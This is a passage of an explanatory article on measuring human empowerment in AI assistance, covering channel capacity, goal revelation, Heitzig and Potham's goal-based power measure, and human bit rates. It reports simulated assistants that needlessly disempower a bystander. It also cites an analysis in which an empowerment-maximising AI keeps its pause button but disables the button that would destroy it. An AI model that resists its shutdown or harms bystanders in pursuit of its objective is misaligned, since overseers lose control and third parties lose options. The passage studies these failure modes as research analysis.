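The definition of empowerment covers the bystander's whole sequence of moves, under the policies that everyone actually follows. The algorithm that estimates it covers only the bystander's first move. For each possible first move, it simulates many futures in which everyone then moves at random, and records where the bystander ends up. It then calculates how many bits of information that final position gives about the first move.

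This can make a large difference. Someone who steps left or right three times on an open row of tiles can end up in four different places, so their capacity is 2 bits. If they step at random, their final position carries 1.81 bits about the three steps together, but only 0.31 bits about the first one. The estimate can also exaggerate a loss. If a box leaves the bystander only a long detour, they can still get anywhere given enough time, but someone moving at random will rarely find the detour.

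The assistant also moves at random in these simulated futures, so its training affects the estimate only through the states it brings about. A box the assistant left in a corridor lowers the bystander's estimate, but a habit of blocking whatever the bystander does next would not. The one-step channel model has the opposite limitation, because it includes only interference between simultaneous actions.

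The layouts make harm to the bystander more likely. The program that generates them puts the user in a spot with few exits and boxes nearby, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore has a reason to move boxes, and the bystander starts with freedom of movement that the moved boxes can take away. This is a sensible way to study how the harm arises, but the percentages can't be used to predict how often it would happen in a home or an office.

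The two people are also simulated. They follow fixed route-finding rules and never learn from what the assistant does to them. A real bystander might move the box back or complain to the user, which could reduce their loss.

### Did the bystander have to lose?

The assistants faced the same layouts, so the rates of 96% and 27% imply that in at least 69% of layouts, the bystander lost influence to the goal-seeking assistant but not to the one that maximised the user's empowerment. The environment alone can't have forced those losses. But the two assistants may not have helped the user equally, and if the goal-seeking one helped more, the extra help may have required those losses.

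A hallway layout in the earlier version of the paper gives clearer evidence of a needless loss. The assistant started in the user's way and pushed a box aside, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It never pulled the box back. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have gained as much if the assistant had simply stepped out of the way.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts that differed in the position of the goal and of a key that each person had to pick up first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than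 with the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment.

The user's loss doesn't prove the trade-off was forced either. Maximising a sum counts a bit for the bystander the same as a bit for the user, so the assistant will give up some of the user's influence whenever the bystander gains more. A more direct test would train the assistant to maximise the bystander's influence without reducing the user's below what a dedicated assistant provides. If the bystander still lost out, that would be good evidence of a forced trade-off.

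Whether people gain or lose here also depends on the baseline. In one of the layouts, the joint assistant gave the user less than a dedicated assistant would have, but it gave both people more empowerment and more reward than an assistant acting at random.

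## Do more bits mean more control over what a person wants?

More empowerment doesn't always give people more of what they want, because channel capacity counts every distinguishable result equally. For example, someone locked in a room who can set the wall to any of 1,000 shades of white has about 10 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only open or close the door has 1 bit.

### From attained goals to bits

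Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how empowerment relates to a person's chance of attaining their goals. Suppose the person has one of N possible goals, G, and the AI doesn't know which. Let Aⁿ be the person's sequence of actions and Rⁿ the resulting sequence of states. Then

floor set by goal attainment ≤ I(G;Rⁿ) ≤ I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation, I(G;Rⁿ), is how much an observer learns about the person's goal from the states. I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the states.

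The floor comes from a guessing argument. If no sequence of states can satisfy two goals at once, an observer can guess the person's goal by checking which one they attained. Suppose all goals are equally likely beforehand, and the person attains theirs with average probability c. The guess is then right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates errors in guessing to uncertainty, then puts goal revelation at no less than

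log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

as long as c is at least 1/N. With four goals and c = 0.9, the floor is 1.37 bits, which is exactly what the four-button controller carried when one press in ten went to the wrong corner. If the person always succeeds, the floor is log₂ N.

Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the states only through the person's actions. The difference is I(Aⁿ → Rⁿ|G), the part of the person's influence that their goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of experimenting or hesitating. It is zero when the person's goal fully determines what they do in each situation.

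Empowerment can't be less than the directed information, because it is the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could behave, including how they actually behave.

Someone who pursues one of N goals without any randomness therefore uses at most log₂ N bits, however large the capacity is.

All this assumes that the AI learns about the goal only from what the person does. If the AI can see the last block on the table, it can ignore the brain signal of the man in Los Angeles and still fetch the block for him, so he attains his goal with no influence.

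### High scores for useless interfaces

None of these inequalities works in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two examples.

Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven switches unrelated to the rooms. A robot can either make the switches work and keep the rooms shut, or open the rooms and disable the switches. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can enter one of the four at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

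| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Rooms only | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore keep the rooms shut. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit. The person could use the switches to signal which room they wanted, but that would reveal at most 2 bits about their goal and wouldn't open the room.

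The second example has two goals, which could be the kitchen and the garden for the user of a robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair goes where the user asks 90% of the time and otherwise stays put, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two commands, the user never gets where they want to go, but an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the goal. Empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both cases, because swapping the commands doesn't make the destinations any harder to tell apart.

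The swap does lasting harm only if the user doesn't adapt. A user who noticed it could reach the kitchen by asking for the garden, and be as well off as before. But people don't always get a second try, and an interface with hundreds of scrambled commands would take a long time to learn. Reddy and colleagues noticed the same problem with scrambled keys. They assumed that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface, so their score also counts how well the situation predicts the user's command.

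### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it.

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Of the observer's initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, about 1.69 remained because the outcomes were noisy and 0.14 because some goals called for the same action.

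Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did in 41.8%. States picked at random would match in only 2%, so the measures are closely related, but an AI that maximised one would often choose a different state from an AI that maximised another.

Those figures probably overstate how well the measures agree in practice. Every outcome was a goal and no commands were swapped, so neither failure could occur. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

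For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor on goal revelation, based on how often users get what they want and how often they would get it by chance. If those rates are 90% and 25%, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. A developer could estimate this floor from records, but would have to know what each user was trying to do. The success rate also matters separately, because the floor would be positive even for a system that always avoided the user's goal. With the same 25% chance rate, that system's floor would be 0.42 bits.

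### Counting goals instead of results

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that they would attain it if they tried, with some discount for delay. Their individual power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable control. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Their channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

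The AI needs a list of goals the person might have and a model of how they would pursue each one, but it doesn't need to know what the person actually wants. In the 2025 version, this model combines habits and social norms with deliberate choices that usually, but not always, favour the better option. People in the model also expect the worst outcome the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments.

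Because the measure accounts for human error, more options can reduce a person's power. Suppose a person picks the right item from a menu of k items with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1), which is 95% for two items and 17% for a hundred. By Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, the person's power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 items. A menu of 100 items gives 1.5 bits of power, although its capacity is 6.6 bits.

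Mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. If people choose wrongly 10% of the time and each step of delay lowers C(g) by 1%, asking once raises C(g) from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly. Capacity doesn't give the AI this reason, because it is calculated for a sender who makes the best possible use of the channel.

The disadvantage is that the result depends on the list of goals. If the list contains only the four rooms, the measure favours opening them. But if a designer also lists every pattern of the seven switches as a goal, the measure favours the useless switches, just as capacity does. Ignoring delay, a person with working switches can reach 64 patterns in three steps, counting the starting one, which gives 6 bits. With open rooms, they have only the four rooms and the starting pattern, which gives 2.3 bits.

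Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen or manipulated list could distort the result. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state a goal. This leaves the designer less to decide but also counts states that nobody cares about.

The 2025 paper tested the goal-based measure in a small grid world where every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way. An assistant that maximised the person's capacity would also have had a reason to open the door, because the person could then reach more cells. So the test shows that the goal-based measure can produce helpful behaviour, but not that it works better than maximising capacity.

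An AI that maximised this measure might not always give people the control they want over it. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help.

### Bits that matter and bits that don't

The same problem affects the region of influence that a person and an AI can have together. In a new example, a kitchen robot serves one of eight meals on one of eight plates. The person eating cares about the meal but not the plate. The AI makes all its choices at random.

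| Who chooses | Person's limit | AI's limit | How often the person gets the meal they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses both | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Person chooses the meal, AI the plate | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| AI chooses the meal, person the plate | 3 | 3 | 12.5% |

If the person lets the AI choose the plate, they lose half of their bits but still control everything they care about. If the two then swap roles, so that the AI chooses the meal and the person chooses the plate, each still has 3 bits and the capacity region is the same square, but the person gets the meal they want only one time in eight.

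One way to fix this within the channel model is to replace R with V, the part of the result that the person cares about. The limits for the person and the AI then become (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so only the harmful change affects them. V contains no information that isn't in R, so none of the limits can rise and the new region lies inside the old one.

But V doesn't solve the problem of swapped commands. If the robot always served pasta when the person ordered soup, and mixed up the other orders just as consistently, the person would still have 3 bits of influence over the meal. Someone also has to decide what belongs in V, and people's concerns change. If the person hurts their wrist and some of the plates are too heavy to lift, the 3 bits they gave up will start to matter.

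### How many bits can a person use?

A large capacity also helps little if a person can't act fast enough to use it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from the past century and puts human output at about 10 bits per second. Only differences that affect the task count, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit.

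| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Conversation in English, allowing for context | 13 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Pointing with a brain-computer interface | 0.3–0.5 |

The conversation figure comes from *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), which explains that the figure is lower than the 39 bits for speech because a listener who has followed the conversation finds each word less surprising. The pointing figures come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

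Researchers dispute how widely the limit of 10 bits applies. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This exception could matter when a person's balance or grip directly affects a machine. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so they leave open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans.

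The task determines whether the person or the environment is the bottleneck. Someone who can approve or veto one AI proposal a minute can send at most 1 bit a minute, far less than they could express, so the environment is the bottleneck. With the brain-computer interface in the table, the interface is the bottleneck, since people achieve more than ten times the bit rate with a mouse. With the side thrusters in Simmons and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, the player is the bottleneck, because people press them far less often than the game allows.

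An AI can take away much of a person's capacity with little harm if the person makes choices more slowly than the channel can carry them. Suppose a shared cursor moves 50 times a second. The person makes ten left-or-right choices a second and holds each one for five moves, while the AI tosses a coin before every move to decide which way to push. This halves the person's capacity, from 50 bits per second to 25. But the AI hides a choice only if it pushes the other way on all five moves, which happens on average once in 32 choices. The person's influence therefore falls only from 10 bits per second to 9.7.

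A slow sender can still control a great deal if the machine fills in the details. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, such as a request for a sip of beer, and the machine would work out the movements. The less the machine can work out, the more the person's bit rate matters. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, argues that the time people spend instructing an AI agent can never fall to zero, because each task contains something new that only the person can supply. Loosmore assumes, without measuring it, that speech can convey this new information at up to about 20 bits per second.

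### The case for ignoring goals

The main argument for capacity is that it needs no model of what people want. Such models can be wrong, as in *AvE*'s test with the boxed-in person, when the true goal was missing from the assistant's list. Heitzig and Potham also avoid guessing a person's actual goal, but their measure needs a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour. They warn that convenient but inaccurate models could lead an AI into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

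Capacity also depends partly on such judgements, because someone has to decide what counts as a different result. If the designer of the kitchen robot leaves the plates out of R, capacity gives the right answer in all three arrangements, but only because the designer already knows that the plates don't matter.

Capacity is more dependable for showing when a person has too little control. A person needs at least log₂ N bits (the floor above) to be sure of attaining any of N separate goals, unless the AI learns what they want some other way. The person in the kitchen can therefore go from 6 bits to 3 and still get any of the eight meals every time. At 2 bits, they will get the meal they want at most about 86% of the time on average, however well the interface is designed.
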